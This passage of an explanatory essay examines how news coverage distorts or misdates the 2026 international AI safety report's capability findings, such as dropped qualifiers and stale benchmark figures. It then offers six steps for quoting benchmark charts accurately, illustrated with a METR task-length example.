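The closest thing to an update is the United Nations panel's July 2026 report, the first in a separate series of periodic assessments, according to The Indian Express' *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. It has newer capability figures and is a good starting point for readers who want a recent synthesis for policymakers.

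Its findings also change as others retell them. Phillips (2026), in *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI*, writes that FrontierMath performance rose from 19% to 88% "in one year". She leaves out the tiers and the "best published score" label from the panel's chart. The 19% score is from January 2025 and the panel's results run to spring 2026, so the rise probably took more than a year.

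Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the panel's finding that the complexity of AI's tasks doubles every four to seven months. This range usefully corrects the seven months in the February report. But "complexity," which Bengio and colleagues also use in section 1.1, is the wrong word. Nguyen and Fithian's results show that task length can grow from 2 minutes to 30 with little change in difficulty.

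### Old results at new launches

On 10 September 2026, the Kenyan journalist Newton Kimaiyo reported on a meeting at Daystar University where speakers presented the report's key findings to policymakers and academics. The headline of his article, *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* (Kimaiyo, 2026), calls the report new, although it was seven months old and its evidence was more than nine months old. The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* even describes the report as "released at Daystar University". The age of the evidence matters because Kenya was validating a draft AI policy at the time.

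More qualifiers are also lost at this stage. Bengio and colleagues write that adoption rates "likely remain below 10%" across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Kimaiyo's article drops both "likely" and "much of", and puts adoption across the three regions below 10%. The Standard drops only "likely".

Neither Kenyan article gives a benchmark score or a time horizon. Both repeat general statements, and The Standard adds a list of things that AI systems can do, such as generating computer code. Statements of this kind tend to stay accurate, because AI systems rarely lose abilities they have gained. Statements about what AI *cannot* do are riskier to repeat. The table of limitations in section 1.2 includes "independently executing multi-day projects", and anyone who quotes that line months later has to check whether it is still true.

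Even official pages can have misleading dates. The Australian department's page *International AI safety report 2026* lists a publication date of 3 February 2025 and a last update of 1 June 2026. The first is a year too early, and the second could make the findings seem four months newer than they are.

### Quoting a chart

Anyone who quotes one of the charts can avoid most of these problems with six steps:

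1. Name the benchmark and its version, including any subset. "FrontierMath, Tiers 1 to 3" and "FrontierMath Tier 4" are different tests.
2. Give the date of the result or the data cut-off. The publication date alone makes the result look newer than it is.
3. Identify who ran the test. If it was the developer of the model, the reader should know.
4. State the success threshold for a task length. For a score, state what share of the tasks it represents and how many attempts the system had, if the evaluator gives this.
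5. Describe the comparison group. "People with a PhD in the field of each question" is much clearer than "experts".
6. Look for a newer value on the evaluator's own page. If it comes from a different version of the test, report it separately and don't calculate a growth rate from the two.

Applied to the sentence on coding in the key developments, the steps give:

> In results up to November 2025 on METR's original software tasks, the best AI agents succeeded about 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer new to the project about half an hour. A year earlier, the task length at that success rate was under 10 minutes. In May 2026, using a revised set of tasks, METR estimated that it was about three hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

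This version is more than twice as long as the original, and a press officer would reasonably object. A shorter version can keep the success rate and the date: "As of November 2025, AI agents succeeded about four times in five on software tasks that take a person half an hour." The evaluator and the comparison with the previous year can go in the next sentence or in a note. The success rate should stay in the sentence, because the same results could support a task length of half an hour, two hours or a whole working day, depending on the success rate chosen.
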